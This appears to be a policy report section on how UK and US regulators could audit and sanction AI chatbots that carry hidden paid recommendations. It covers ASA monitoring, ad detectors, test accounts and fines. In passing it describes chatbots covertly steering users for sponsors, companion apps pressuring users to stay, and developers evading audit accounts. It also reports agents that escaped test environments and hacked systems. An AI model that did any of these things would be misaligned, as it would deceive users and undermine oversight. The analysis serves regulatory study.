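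People worry about some advertising problems that they cannot easily report. In a YouGov survey of 6,808 people for the ASA's *Understanding Advertising*, 52% were concerned about misleading customer reviews and 48% about advertisements that omit key information. But a reader can't complain about a particular omission without first finding out what the advertiser left out.

The ASA resolved 40,119 complaints in 2025 and did not investigate 36,378 of them, or 91%. Many of these probably raised nothing that the code prohibits, but staff still had to read them.

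### Companies that report their rivals

Competitors are better than the public at spotting false claims. The ASA received 146,062 complaints from 2010 to 2014, of which 96% came from the public and 1% from competitors. Misleading advertising was the subject of 94% of competitors' complaints and 51% of the public's. Advertisers accepted, or the ASA found valid, 64% of competitors' complaints and 22% of the public's. Although competitors made only 1% of complaints, at least one competitor was a complainant in 13% of the rulings the ASA published in those years (629 of 4,832).

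Competitors complained nearly ten times as often in 2014 as in 2010, though from a low base. CAP extended its code to companies' own websites in 2011, which probably explains much of the increase, since 57% of competitors' complaints concerned the internet.

Of the 437 firms that complained in a published case, 353 did so only once. A few complained often and rarely attracted complaints, and others did the reverse. BT, Virgin, Sky, Tesco and Asda ranked near the top for both complaints made and complaints received. They are very large advertisers in markets where companies compete on price, so they would probably appear on both lists even if they behaved no worse than anyone else. Their rankings could also mean that they use the code to attack competitors while breaking it themselves. The most frequent complainants did not win significantly more often than the occasional ones, which suggests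 that they had not become much better at building a case.

British complaints therefore have the same weakness as NAD's caseload in the United States. A regulator that relied on complaints from rival companies would spend much of its time on broadband and supermarket ads.

### How Active Ad Monitoring works

The ASA built its own system, Active Ad Monitoring, to search for breaches without waiting for a complaint. According to an ASA briefing note, the system captures advertisements from social media, search engines and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own tools and proprietary datasets. It also collects influencers' posts. AI models then screen this material for advertisements that are relevant to a particular topic or likely to break a particular rule.

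Each week ASA experts receive a list of the flagged advertisements, with an explanation of the possible problem in each. They decide which are real problems, then contact the advertiser or ask the platform to remove the advertisement. The ASA uses what they learn to improve the system's next search.

A July 2025 case shows the kind of breach the ASA looks for. HealthExpress, an online pharmacy, advertised a "once-a-week" treatment without naming a medicine, but the ad offered a 10% discount and showed part of an injection pen. British law prohibits advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, and the ASA ruled that such hints were enough to break the rule. Software can search fairly easily for phrases like "weight-loss injections" and pictures of pens once a ruling has established that they count as advertising a prescription-only medicine.

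The system scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023, and nearly 60 million in 2025. According to the ASA, it contributed to 36 regulatory projects that year, and 68 of the ASA's 298 formal rulings came from cases its data scientists had identified. The system can only screen advertisements it can capture, so access to them matters as much as the AI does. The ASA obtained commitments from Google and Meta to improve its access to their advertising libraries over several years.

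### Why 22,383 removals do not measure compliance

The ASA's work led advertisers or platforms to amend or remove 22,383 advertisements in 2025. All but 399 of these, about 98%, were for prescription-only medicines. The total was 34% lower than the 33,903 in 2024, according to Gordons LLP's *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025).

That fall is hard to interpret, because advertisers may have obeyed the rules more often, or the ASA may have spent its time on problems that take longer to fix. The figures without medicines are even harder to interpret. The table combines figures from ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2024* and *Mid-year report 2025*, and the 2023 removals are calculated from the percentage change.

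| January to June | Advertisements scanned | Amended or removed, excluding prescription-only medicines |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 580,000 | about 800 |
| 2024 | 11.8 million | 2,174 |
| 2025 | 22 million | 197 |

The ASA scanned 38 times as many advertisements in early 2025 as two years earlier and secured about a quarter as many removals. Removals per advertisement scanned therefore fell about 150-fold, but this doesn't measure how much more honest British advertising became. A single project aimed at a common and easily corrected fault can add thousands of removals, and the number drops again when the project ends.

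To estimate a compliance rate, a regulator must count the advertisements it checks and make sure they are typical of the whole. It can do this by choosing them at random, so that every advertisement has the same chance of selection. If 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen advertisements break a rule, the true breach rate is probably between about 3% and 5%, regardless of how many advertisements the regulator has removed that year. Repeating the check a year later would show whether advertisers had improved.

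CAP has started to publish compliance rates as well as removals. CAP (2026) tracked paid advertisements for prescription-only weight-loss medicines from February 2025 to January 2026 and found that compliance improved significantly after it took action. The change in compliance is a much better test of enforcement than the number of removals, 22,383.

### What the alcohol trial found

For its *Pulse Report* (2025), the ASA tried to measure compliance across a whole sector. Its system collected nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements for alcohol and related products and venues over one month in early 2025. The ASA gave a large language model the code's alcohol rules, examples from past rulings and the principles the ASA's experts use. The model assessed each advertisement's text and images against all of the rules, and experts reviewed everything it flagged.

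About 96% of the alcohol advertisements appeared to comply, with a margin of error of one percentage point. About 2% very likely broke the rules, for example by claiming that a drink was "Gentle on the Waistline" or by promoting unlimited drinking. The remaining 2% or so were borderline.

Advertisements for alcohol-free products did far worse, with possible problems in 48% of them. Nearly all of the flagged advertisements lacked a clear statement of alcoholic strength, which the code requires because some drinks sold as alcohol-free contain up to 0.5% alcohol. People who avoid alcohol completely need to know the strength, but few would think to report that it was missing.

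In the trial, about 40% of the advertisements the model flagged had a possible breach, and the model found about 65% of all the advertisements with one. The ASA could estimate the 65% figure only because its experts also checked a sample of advertisements that the model had passed. In a batch of 6,000 advertisements, 240 of them with problems, a model this accurate would flag about 390, of which 156 would have real problems, and miss the other 84 problem advertisements. Experts would have to read 390 advertisements instead of 6,000, but a regulator that counted only the confirmed problems would report a breach rate of 2.6% when the true rate was 4%.

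The 96% figure has limits too. The ASA assessed every alcohol advertisement that its system could capture, not a random sample of those that people saw. The trial also covered only paid advertising, whereas 84% of the removals in the first half of 2025 involved unpaid material. It is still the best model in the ASA's records for monitoring chatbots, because it produced a rate, checked the AI's errors and found a widespread breach that the public hadn't complained about.

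### Why most chatbot breaches would stay hidden

In 2025, the ASA received about four complaints per television case, because many people saw the same commercial, but little more than one per online case. A chatbot's answer may reach only one person, and if that person misses the problem, nobody else will have the chance to spot it.

The conversation is also private, so a system that scans public advertising cannot capture it. The AI's answer depends on what the user wrote, and often on earlier chats, so an investigator cannot reproduce it by visiting the same page. Asking the same question again, even from the same account, may produce a different answer.

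Complaints would still catch conduct that annoys people. Users are likely to notice a companion chatbot that begs them to stay or an assistant that keeps pushing its paid version. A button that sent the regulator the full conversation, with the user's permission, would provide better evidence than a screenshot. The button would do little about paid steering, which most participants in the bookshop experiment failed to notice.

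Advertisements shown separately beside the answer are easier to monitor. If OpenAI gave the ASA access to a library of its advertisements, as Google and Meta have promised to do with theirs, Active Ad Monitoring could screen them much as it screens other advertisements. The library would have to record the topics that triggered each advertisement, because a claim that is harmless beside a question about recipes might be irresponsible beside one about an eating disorder.

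### Test accounts

The ASA already checks where advertisements appear by using avatars, which are online profiles that resemble a child's or give no clear sign of the user's age. In the results that Gordons LLP summarises, 133 of the 82,657 advertisements shown (about 0.16%) were age-restricted and reached one of these avatars. An auditor could use similar accounts to ask a chatbot about running shoes, mattresses and pensions.

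AI agents make such accounts much cheaper to run. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that each play a person with characteristics taken from survey data. The researchers compare the same simulated person under different conditions, so the agent's quirks should largely cancel out. This method would suit a comparison of chatbot accounts with and without advertisements.

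The method also works for persuasion that nobody has paid for. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) used simulated conversations to look for persuasive techniques that chatbots use unprompted in everyday exchanges, and allowed for differences in topic, model and user response. A regulator could use the same approach to check how often an assistant plays on users' feelings when they have asked only for information.

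Test accounts have the great advantage of not needing the developer's permission, but they are less realistic than real users' accounts. A new account lacks years of chats for the model to draw on, and an agent may not write like a lonely teenager or a worried pensioner. A developer that wanted to cheat might also recognise an account that asks about shoes 10,000 times and show it unbiased answers.

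Developers could also dispute the results. Maier and colleagues found that the published description of an earlier study of sponsored recommendations was not enough to reproduce its rates easily, and the randomness of each trial made this harder. An auditor would therefore have to keep every transcript, along with the date, the exact questions and the model version, if the developer disclosed it.

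### Checking real conversations without reading them

Using real conversations solves the problem of realism, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and would reasonably object if an advertising regulator read those conversations. To protect their privacy, the developer could run the auditor's software on its own computers and release only aggregate figures, such as the share of shopping conversations in which the chatbot recommended a sponsor's product. It could withhold any figure based on very few people, so that nobody could work out whose conversations it described.

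The auditor would have to choose the sample, or the developer could leave out conversations that reflect badly on it. To measure the software's mistakes, as the ASA's experts did in the alcohol trial, someone would also need to read a small number of transcripts with personal details removed. Users could volunteer their conversations for this, although volunteers may not be typical users.

A log cannot show what the chatbot would have written without the payment. But the developer could remove the personal details from real questions and compare how the chatbot answers them with and without the payment. This would be more realistic than using a test account's questions.

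Log review is also useful for detecting persuasion that builds up slowly. Two hundred simulated farewells were enough to find manipulative replies in companion apps, but only logs of real users' conversations over time could show whether an app puts more pressure on people who have become attached to it.

### Access to instructions, models and payments

An auditor with access to the developer's systems could look directly for the cause of steering. If the model had been instructed to favour Stride shoes, the auditor would find the instruction in a minute, whereas detecting the steering from outside might take thousands of conversations. A preference that came from training would take longer to trace than an instruction.

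The developer's accounts may be even more revealing, since a flat fee that never shows in the AI's answers would still appear in a contract and a bank statement. Financial auditors routinely read both in confidence.

In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, already advises that companies using AI in advertising need to understand what information enters the system and which inferences about people influence the choice of advertisement. They should also have evidence about their suppliers' data and controls, rather than relying only on labels or promises in a contract. This advice concerns personal data and does not require unbiased answers, but records of what the advertising system received would also help an auditor check whether any of that information reached the model that writes the answers.

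An auditor can get internal access only through the developer's cooperation or legal powers, and has to trust that the model it inspects is the one the public uses. Outside test accounts can check this. If the inspected model recommends the Stride 4 in 31% of answers and the public model does so in 45%, the developer needs to explain the difference.

### Software that detects advertisements in answers

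In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can recognise an advertisement that a language model has blended into an answer. They trained detectors on answers from search assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, into which language models had inserted advertisements for real products. They then imitated an advertiser trying to evade detection, by changing the style of the advertisement, using newer models to write it, or both.

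The table shows the share of advertisements that three of the detectors found. The hard test used subtle advertisements, written by newer models, that gave factual reasons to buy. The last column comes from applying the published accuracy figures to the 4,316 test answers without advertisements.

| Detector | Advertisements like those in training | Hard test | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
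| ModernBERT, which labels individual words | 99.8% | 98.9% | about 0.2% |
| MPNet, which examines pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% | about 0.3% |
| Random forest, which looks for telltale words | 91.4% | 43.0% | about 5% |

The best detector performed almost as well after the change of style. The random forest, a simpler method that would run easily on a phone, missed more than half of the subtle advertisements. Emotional and openly promotional advertisements were generally easier to find, so a rule enforced only with weak detectors would encourage advertisers to be subtler.

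False alarms matter more when advertisements are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers contain a hidden advertisement of the kind that is hardest to detect. The best detector would find 989 of them and wrongly flag roughly 220 clean answers, so about four in five of its flags would be correct. The random forest would find 430 and wrongly flag about 5,300, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

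The best detector's results are impressive, but its task was easier than finding paid steering. The researchers added their advertisements to finished answers, so there was always promotional text to find. If a chatbot recommends the Stride 4 because of a payment, its wording may be identical to that of an honest recommendation. If it leaves out the Corran 2 for the same reason, there is no promotional text to detect. Heineking and colleagues also describe proposals for auctions in which advertisers would bid to influence each successive word. The entire answer might then lean slightly towards the highest bidder without containing a distinct advertisement.

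Detectors might be most useful on users' own devices, as part of an ad blocker. When the software found a likely advertisement in an answer, it could offer to send the answer to the regulator. People could then report advertising they would not have noticed themselves. However, advertisers could test their wording against any freely available detector.

### How many conversations would reveal steering?

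Suppose a chatbot steers its users in 1% of answers, and an auditor can recognise a steered answer on sight, perhaps from a commission link. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include no steered ones is 0.99ⁿ. An auditor who checks 100 answers therefore has a 63% chance of finding at least one steered answer. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 answers, and estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500.

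The task is far harder if steered answers look like honest ones. The auditor can then only compare how often the chatbot recommends the Stride 4 with and without the payment. If the Stride 4 comes first in 31% of answers without the payment, and the payment changes one answer in 100, its share rises to 32%, a difference small enough that chance alone often produces it.

| What the auditor wants to find | Conversations needed |
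|---|---|
| At least one recognisable steered answer, when 1% are steered | 299 |
| A rise from 31% to 32% in recommendations for the Stride 4 | About 34,000 with the payment and 34,000 without |
| A rise from 31% to 41% | About 360 with the payment and 360 without |

The last two rows give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a test that would flag an innocent developer 5% of the time. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce the numbers in those rows somewhat.

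An outsider could use AI agents to hold 68,000 conversations, but the developer would probably notice them, and only the developer can switch the payment off. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to detect small amounts of steering that leave no visible trace.

An auditor who knew which topics to test would need far fewer conversations. If the steered 1% were all questions about running shoes, and such questions made up 5% of conversations, the chatbot would be steering one shoe question in five. If the auditor could recognise steered answers, asking 14 questions about running shoes would then give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The quickest way to find out which topics to test is to read the developer's contracts with its sponsors.

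## Sanctions and the regulator behind the code

The ASA cannot fine advertisers. It relies on publicity and on media companies that agree not to carry an advertisement, and it can turn to regulators with legal powers if these measures fail. Most advertisers it rules against comply. ASA and CAP report that they enforced 97% of formal investigations in the first half of 2025, up from 92% a year earlier. But few cases reach a formal investigation, and an AI developer would be harder to deal with than most advertisers because it publishes its chatbot's answers itself.

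### From a published ruling to Trading Standards

CAP pursues advertisers that ignore a ruling. It usually gives them 24 hours to amend or withdraw the advertisement, because they have had plenty of time to make their case. CAP acts without a ruling only when the breach is clear-cut, meaning the rules can't reasonably be interpreted another way. The usual deadline is then five working days. Asking for an independent review does not normally extend the deadline. If an advertisement is clearly fraudulent or likely to harm people's health, CAP may have it removed before contacting the advertiser.

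If the deadline passes, the ASA and CAP choose from several sanctions, listed here in roughly rising order of severity.

| Sanction | How it works | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published ruling | The ASA names the advertiser and explains the breach | Nobody's |
| Refusal of space | CAP sends an alert asking media owners not to sell the advertiser space | Newspapers, poster companies and other media owners |
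| Removal | CAP asks a platform to take down a post, or a search engine to drop a paid listing | Platforms and search engines |
| Public list of offenders | The ASA's website names the advertiser or influencer and describes the problem | Nobody's, although search engines affect how many people see it |
| Warning advertisements | The ASA buys search or social media advertisements about the offender | The company that sells the space |
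| Referral | The ASA passes the case to Trading Standards | Trading Standards, which decides for itself whether to act |

CAP can also ask its members to withdraw trading privileges. Royal Mail, for instance, can cancel an advertiser's bulk discount, which can make a direct mail campaign too expensive to run. Companies whose posters seriously or persistently break the rules on taste or social responsibility may have to submit all their posters for approval for up to two years.

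Media owners cooperate because their trade associations, which are members of CAP, have agreed to seek compliance, and because they usually write the code into their own terms for accepting advertisements. A newspaper that turns away an offender is therefore applying its own contract. The big online platforms have made a weaker commitment. Companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon Ads and TikTok "currently volunteer", in CAP's words, to remove an advertisement when CAP notifies them of a clear-cut breach. Broadcasters' licences require them to enforce ASA rulings, and Ofcom can fine those that don't or withdraw their licences.

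None of these companies can refuse space for a claim that an advertiser makes on its own website. This gap is large because 84% of the advertisements that the ASA and CAP had amended or withdrawn in 2024 were unpaid, and most of those were claims on companies' own websites and social media accounts, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2024*. When the claim is on a company's own website, the ASA can publish the company's name and try to make the entry appear when customers search for the company. A chatbot's answers are in much the same position as the company's website.

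Referral to Trading Standards is meant for advertisers that resist all other sanctions. But ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* states that officials may decide not to investigate, and Mondaq's *Introduction to advertising law* reports that prosecutions have become less common since cuts to local authority budgets. An advertiser that knows this has less reason to fear a referral.

### Naming influencers and warning their followers

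In 2021 the ASA began using a web page to name influencers who repeatedly failed to disclose advertising. The first four had either refused to promise clear labels or broken that promise. The ASA said each would stay on the page for three months while it checked their posts. By June 2026 it had removed 25 influencers whose disclosure had improved. Three remained on the page, *Non compliant social media influencers*, two of them since July 2025.

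The ASA has named roughly 28 influencers in five years. In 2024 alone it contacted more than 150 repeat offenders, according to RPC's *CMA and ASA publish updated influencer guidance on social-media endorsements*. Some of those it didn't name presumably improved after a private warning, but an influencer who breaks the rules is unlikely to be named.

When six influencers did not change after being listed, the ASA bought advertisements on Instagram to warn their followers. City AM's *UK advertising watchdog escalates sanctions against social media influencers* reports that the six had 4.8 million followers between them. The ASA promised to end the campaign once it saw improvement. The sanction is well designed because it reaches the people whom the influencer misled and threatens the trust that makes an influencer worth paying. But the ASA could use the sanction only because Instagram was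 willing to sell it the space.

It is hard to tell how much these sanctions deter anyone. In its 2024 monitoring, the ASA compared a random sample of influencers with accounts that had recently attracted complaints or sanctions. Influencers in the random sample disclosed only "marginally" more of their advertising. But the ASA picked the second group for known or suspected breaches, and those accounts might have disclosed far less without any enforcement. The small gap therefore doesn't show that sanctions fail, and could even mean that they helped.

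The ASA could find out by choosing half of each year's repeat offenders at random and contacting them three months before the others. With about 150 people, the comparison would reveal a large effect on those contacted, but not whether other influencers behave better because they fear being contacted too. The travel figures are discouraging on that question, since travel influencers disclosed only a fifth of their advertisements four years after the list began.

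### Fines of up to 10% of global turnover

Failing to disclose advertising usually breaks consumer law as well as the code. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government agency, has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court. The fine can reach £300,000 or 10% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Arnold & Porter's *Moving At Pace* (2026), the CMA can also order refunds, require changes to a website, and fine companies up to 1% of turnover for ignoring its requests for information. Duane Morris' *Driving away drip pricing* (2026) explains that directors and senior managers can be personally liable for up to £300,000.

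The CMA first used the new powers against Euro Car Parks, which had ignored seven attempts to contact it over three months, including one delivery by hand. According to A&O Shearman's *CMA issues first fine under new direct consumer enforcement powers*, the company engaged only when the CMA gave formal notice that it was considering a penalty. The CMA fined it £473,000. The High Court refused to stop the CMA from naming the company, which then appealed against the fine, according to CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket*. At that point the CMA had not opened an investigation into whether Euro Car Parks had broken consumer law, but it has since done so.

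Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 CMA investigations by October 2026, and more than £11.8 million in fines since April of that year. None of the cases Cochrane names concerns hidden advertising. Most involve prices, such as compulsory fees that appear only at checkout. The closest to hidden advertising are five open investigations into fake or misleading reviews. A fee left out of an advertised price is easy to prove because the evidence is on the company's website. Proving that someone paid for a recommendation requires access to messages and contracts, so the CMA's record on prices is weak evidence of how quickly it could deal with hidden payments.

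The CMA has begun to apply consumer law to AI products. In July 2026 it opened an investigation into how Microsoft told customers about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of its Copilot assistant. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had already made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussions. The CMA expects suppliers to describe an agent as it works in practice. A company would find it hard to defend selling an agent as working for the user while taking commissions that influenced the agent's choices.

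### What happens after NAD refers a case

In the United States, the same role falls mainly to the FTC. NAD referred about 12 cases a year to it from 2013 to 2020, and about five a year from 2021 to 2024. The drop could mean that more companies cooperated, or only that NAD closed fewer difficult cases. FTC lawyers often say at conferences that NAD's referrals "go to the top of the pile", and several cases show how the FTC handles them.

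GlaxoSmithKline challenged Aubio Life Sciences' advertising for its cold sore gel before NAD. Aubio took part in the case but would not drop certain claims, so NAD referred it to the FTC. According to Advertising Law Updates, FTC staff discussed the advertising with Aubio, and the company changed it further. The FTC then sent a closing letter, which ends an inquiry without enforcement action.

The Coldest Water did not respond when NAD asked about influencer videos that showed its products without mentioning them. NAD was concerned that the videos were endorsements that did not comply with the FTC's Endorsement Guides, and it referred the matter to the FTC. Advertising Law Updates' *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC?* reports that the FTC told the company about the referral, and that about a month later the company was cooperating with NAD. The FTC closed the matter.

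Implus, which makes shoe insoles, resisted for longer. NAD had found that positive customer reviews were not enough to support claims that the insoles relieved pain and improved comfort, but Implus refused to drop the claims. NAD referred the case to the FTC in March 2018, and the FTC sent its closing letter a year and a half later. By then Implus had dropped a number of the claims and asked retailers to remove them too, according to Advertising Law Updates. It paid no penalty, and may have used some of the claims for many months longer than it would have if it had accepted NAD's decision.

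Of the companies that refused to take part in a NAD review, Hisamitsu appears to have lost the least. After its competitor Pfizer challenged advertising for Salonpas pain patches, Hisamitsu declined to give NAD any information, and the FTC then chose not to act. Pink Sheet's *Salonpas Ad Claims Pass FTC Test After Firm Refuses NAD Review* still advises companies not to copy Hisamitsu, because an FTC investigation can be riskier than a NAD case.

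These four cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that the FTC mainly helps by making companies respond. That is valuable because NAD cannot compel a response. But it does little to deter a company with good lawyers, which can ignore NAD, wait for the FTC to contact it, and then make the changes NAD would have asked for anyway.

A developer might also argue that NAD should not hear its case because another regulator has already examined the product. The a2 Milk Company made this argument after a California agency had reviewed its label. NAD rejected it because only a federal order or consent decree covering the same claims removes a case from NAD's jurisdiction. NAD then referred the company to the FTC.

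### Kalshi refuses an inquiry

Kalshi, a large company, declined to take part in an NAD inquiry into its influencer advertising. It runs a prediction market, where people trade on whether events such as election results will happen. NAD wanted to know whether influencers and affiliates clearly disclosed their connections to Kalshi, and whether the company was doing enough to make sure they followed the FTC's Guides. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Kalshi to Regulatory Authorities* (2026) announced on 8 June 2026 that NAD would refer the case. It went to the FTC, state attorneys general and the social media platforms that carried the advertising, according to MediaPost's *NAD Refers Kalshi To FTC Over Influencer Ads*.

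As of early December 2026, the FTC appears to have taken no public action over Kalshi's influencers. The Implus case took three times as long, so the FTC may still be working on it. Politicians have also questioned the industry's advertising. *Letter to FTC on Prediction Market* (Office of Kevin Mullin, 2026) asked the FTC whether it planned to act against prediction markets and, if not, why their advertising did not warrant action. In August, the New York City Council asked Kalshi and three other companies for information about their marketing, particularly to young people (Gil, *New York City Council Opens Investigation Into Prediction Markets*, 2026).

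Kalshi's most serious trouble is a warning from the federal commodities regulator, and it is unrelated to influencers. In November the regulator told the company it would likely face charges over some of the contracts it had offered, according to Wilkins (2026) in *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi*. Kalshi called the matter a procedural error.

Euro Car Parks and Kalshi both refused to answer questions, but only Euro Car Parks faced a fine for refusing. A code for AI developers would need something like the Competition and Markets Authority's power to demand information.

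### When hiding a payment would be worth the risk

A sanction deters a company that cares only about money if the cost of getting caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. The CMA's first fine on a company for breaking consumer law, in April 2026, shows what that cost might be.

The AA, a British motoring company, had left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of its advertised prices for driving lessons. Macfarlanes' *The price isn't right* explains how the CMA arrived at the fine:

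1. It judged the harm moderate and the AA's culpability high, and started from 15% of the parent company's £1.45 billion UK turnover, or £217.5 million.
2. It took off 5% because the AA had cooperated.
3. It decided that the remaining £206.6 million was disproportionate, partly because lessons were a small part of the business and the breach had lasted less than a year, and cut the figure to £7 million.
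4. It took off 40% because the AA admitted the breach and settled, which left £4.2 million.

The AA had collected about £800,000 in these fees, and the CMA also ordered it to refund more than £760,000. Getting caught therefore cost the company almost £5 million, about six times what it had gained. At that cost, breaking the rule would still be profitable on average if the chance of getting caught were below about 16%. With a penalty at the CMA's starting figure of £217.5 million, a 0.4% chance of getting caught would have been enough to deter the company.

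Suppose that a chatbot developer with a global turnover of £10 billion earns £20 million a year from British sales of products that its model secretly favours. In the bookshop experiment, people chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time without a label and 55.5% with one. If the rule required labels and the developer's income fell in the same proportion, it would still earn £18.1 million, so hiding the payments would bring in only £1.9 million more. But if the rule banned paid steering, obeying it would cost the developer the full £20 million.

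The table shows how likely detection would have to be before obeying was cheaper, assuming the developer would also have to repay the £20 million.

| Rule | Gain from breaking it | Chance needed if the fine is as large relative to the income as the AA's (£105 million) | Chance needed at the maximum fine (£1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label paid recommendations | £1.9 million | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Take no payment for recommendations | £20 million | 16% | 2% |

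Fines could therefore enforce a labelling rule fairly easily, while a ban on paid steering, which would protect users better, would need either much larger fines or much better detection. The figures for labels are uncertain because the experiment could not rule out an effect twice as large, which would double the chance of detection needed to deter violations, and because users who saw labels everywhere might move to a rival chatbot. Influencers seem to think disclosure costs them more than these figures imply, or more of them would disclose.

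The chance that an outsider would discover a hidden flat fee could easily be below 16%, but employees might make discovery more likely. An influencer can keep a payment secret with one other person, while a developer would need salespeople, engineers and accountants to keep quiet, including those who later left for a competitor.

The calculation leaves out reputation, which might matter more than the fine to a developer that also sells to banks and hospitals. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who arranges the payments may earn a bonus this year and leave before any fine arrives. Personal liability for directors and senior managers is useful for that reason.

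### Who could refuse an AI developer?

A published ruling against a leading AI developer would reach far more people than one against a mattress company, because the leading developers are so well known. They also could not close down and reopen under another name, as a dubious online shop can.

Refusing advertising space, however, has no obvious equivalent for chatbots. A newspaper can turn away a misleading advertisement, but a chatbot's developer produces the answer, displays it and usually owns the app it appears in. To apply similar pressure, the body enforcing a code would have to find another company that the developer depends on.

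**App stores.** Apple and Google control which apps people can easily install on their phones. They could refer to a persuasion code in their terms, as British media owners do with the CAP Code. This would work well for companion apps, which depend heavily on phones. Before listing one, a store could require it to pass a test of how it responds when simulated users say goodbye. The approach would work less well for the largest chatbots. Keeping ChatGPT off every new phone would be an extreme response to a biased product recommendation, and people could still use the website. Google would also face accusations of self-interest if it removed a competitor's chatbot, because it has one of its own.

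Cloud providers, which rent computers to developers, could cut off a developer's access, but this would punish every user and business that relied on the model. Several providers also compete with the developers they supply or own stakes in them. Because providers should not be reading customers' conversations, they would have to act entirely on someone else's findings. They seem the least suitable gatekeepers, except against a small operator that exists only to deceive people.

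Business customers could also press a developer to follow the code. A bank that builds an assistant on the developer's model, for example, could insist on seeing test results and reserve the right to end its contract if the developer broke the code. It has good reason to, because it could be liable for what its assistant tells customers. But the bank would care mostly about its own assistant, and might not mind how the developer's consumer chatbot recommended products.

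**Sellers.** In ordinary advertising, media owners refuse to carry ads from an advertiser that breaks the code. With paid steering, shoe companies and their agencies could instead refuse to pay a chatbot developer that had broken it. CAP's members already include the trade associations that represent them. The developer would immediately lose money in proportion to how much it had been earning from paid steering. But an organised boycott might raise problems under competition law, and it wouldn't stop a companion chatbot from begging users to stay, since no seller pays for that.

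Because each of these gatekeepers is unreliable or covers only some cases, developers would probably have to agree to sanctions in advance, in a contract with the body that applied the code. Some of the ASA's sanctions would adapt well. Where the ASA buys advertisements to warn an influencer's followers, the body could require the chatbot to show a notice to the users it had steered, whom the developer could identify from its logs. The two-year approval requirement for posters could become a requirement, also lasting two years, to have each new version of a model independently tested before release. The body could also suspend paid recommendations for one kind of product until the developer passed a new test, which would be far more proportionate than removing the whole app.

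Refunds could be practical too. The AA had the payment details of everyone it had overcharged, so it could return the money without waiting for claims. A developer that earned commissions would have records of many of the sales, but working out how much each buyer had lost would be harder.

### Legal penalties for AI developers

A developer could still refuse to sign such a contract, or leave when a ruling went against it. The consequences would then depend on the law, and the largest penalties do not always apply to the most likely offences.

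In the European Union, breaching the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban requires significant harm, so it would rarely apply to a biased shopping recommendation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking their separate duties under the Act, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. The planned investigations follow incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, not complaints about persuasion.

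The FTC is already investigating the same two companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which concern possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has announced no penalty against either company. The inquiries show that it is willing to use its ordinary powers over deceptive practices to make leading developers hand over internal records, which an investigator of paid steering would need.

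The FTC's power to punish is more limited. Unless a company has broken a specific rule, such as the one on fake reviews, the FTC generally has to obtain an order forbidding the deceptive practice, and can seek penalties only if the company then disobeys it. A developer that hid payments might therefore keep much of what it had earned before the order, which makes the FTC a weaker deterrent than the CMA, at least for a first offence.

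State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. Pozza, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, describe a June 2026 settlement between 18 of them and a former Covid testing company accused of misleading people about prices and how soon they would get their results. The company agreed to pay $3.6 million in restitution and $1.25 million to the states. A leading AI developer could easily pay such sums, but would find it harder to ignore 18 states that wanted different changes to its chatbot.

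## Who writes the code and who pays for it

An AI developer that agreed in advance to accept sanctions would want a say in the rules, and someone would have to pay for enforcing them. Writing the rules and funding their enforcement both give an industry a chance to weaken its own code. British advertisers deal with this by giving the jobs to separate bodies. CAP writes the code, the ASA Council applies it, and the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof) and its broadcast counterpart, Basbof, collect the money.

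This division protects individual rulings from industry influence better than it protects the rules. A company cannot escape a ruling by threatening to stop paying, but its trade association may sit on CAP and help decide what the code prohibits. A committee advises CAP from the consumer's perspective but does not write the rules.

### A levy of £1 in every £1,000

When a company buys advertising space through a media agency, the agency adds a levy of 0.1% to the invoice and passes the money to Asbof or Basbof. ASA's *Our funding* explains that advertisers may refuse to pay the levy but still have to obey the code. Neither the ASA nor the two boards know which advertisers pay, so the ASA could not favour its contributors. ICAS's *SRO Funding Overview* (2018) counted only six countries that used a levy. One was Australia, where the rate is 0.05%, according to AANA's *The Media Levy*.

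The British levy relies on agencies, and much of the market no longer uses them. A small business can buy advertisements directly from Google or Meta with a credit card. Woodford points out in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* that the levy was not designed for these self-service buyers. Google lets some of its direct search advertisers opt in, but they can easily decline.

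The Online Advertising Taskforce's *progress report 2025* (2026), published by the British government, cites a forecast of £46 billion for all UK advertising spending in 2025. A 0.1% levy on that sum would raise £46 million, but according to the ASA's *2025 Financial Report*, Asbof and Basbof provided only £11.1 million, or about 24p for every £1,000 spent. Online advertising now accounts for around 75% of spending.

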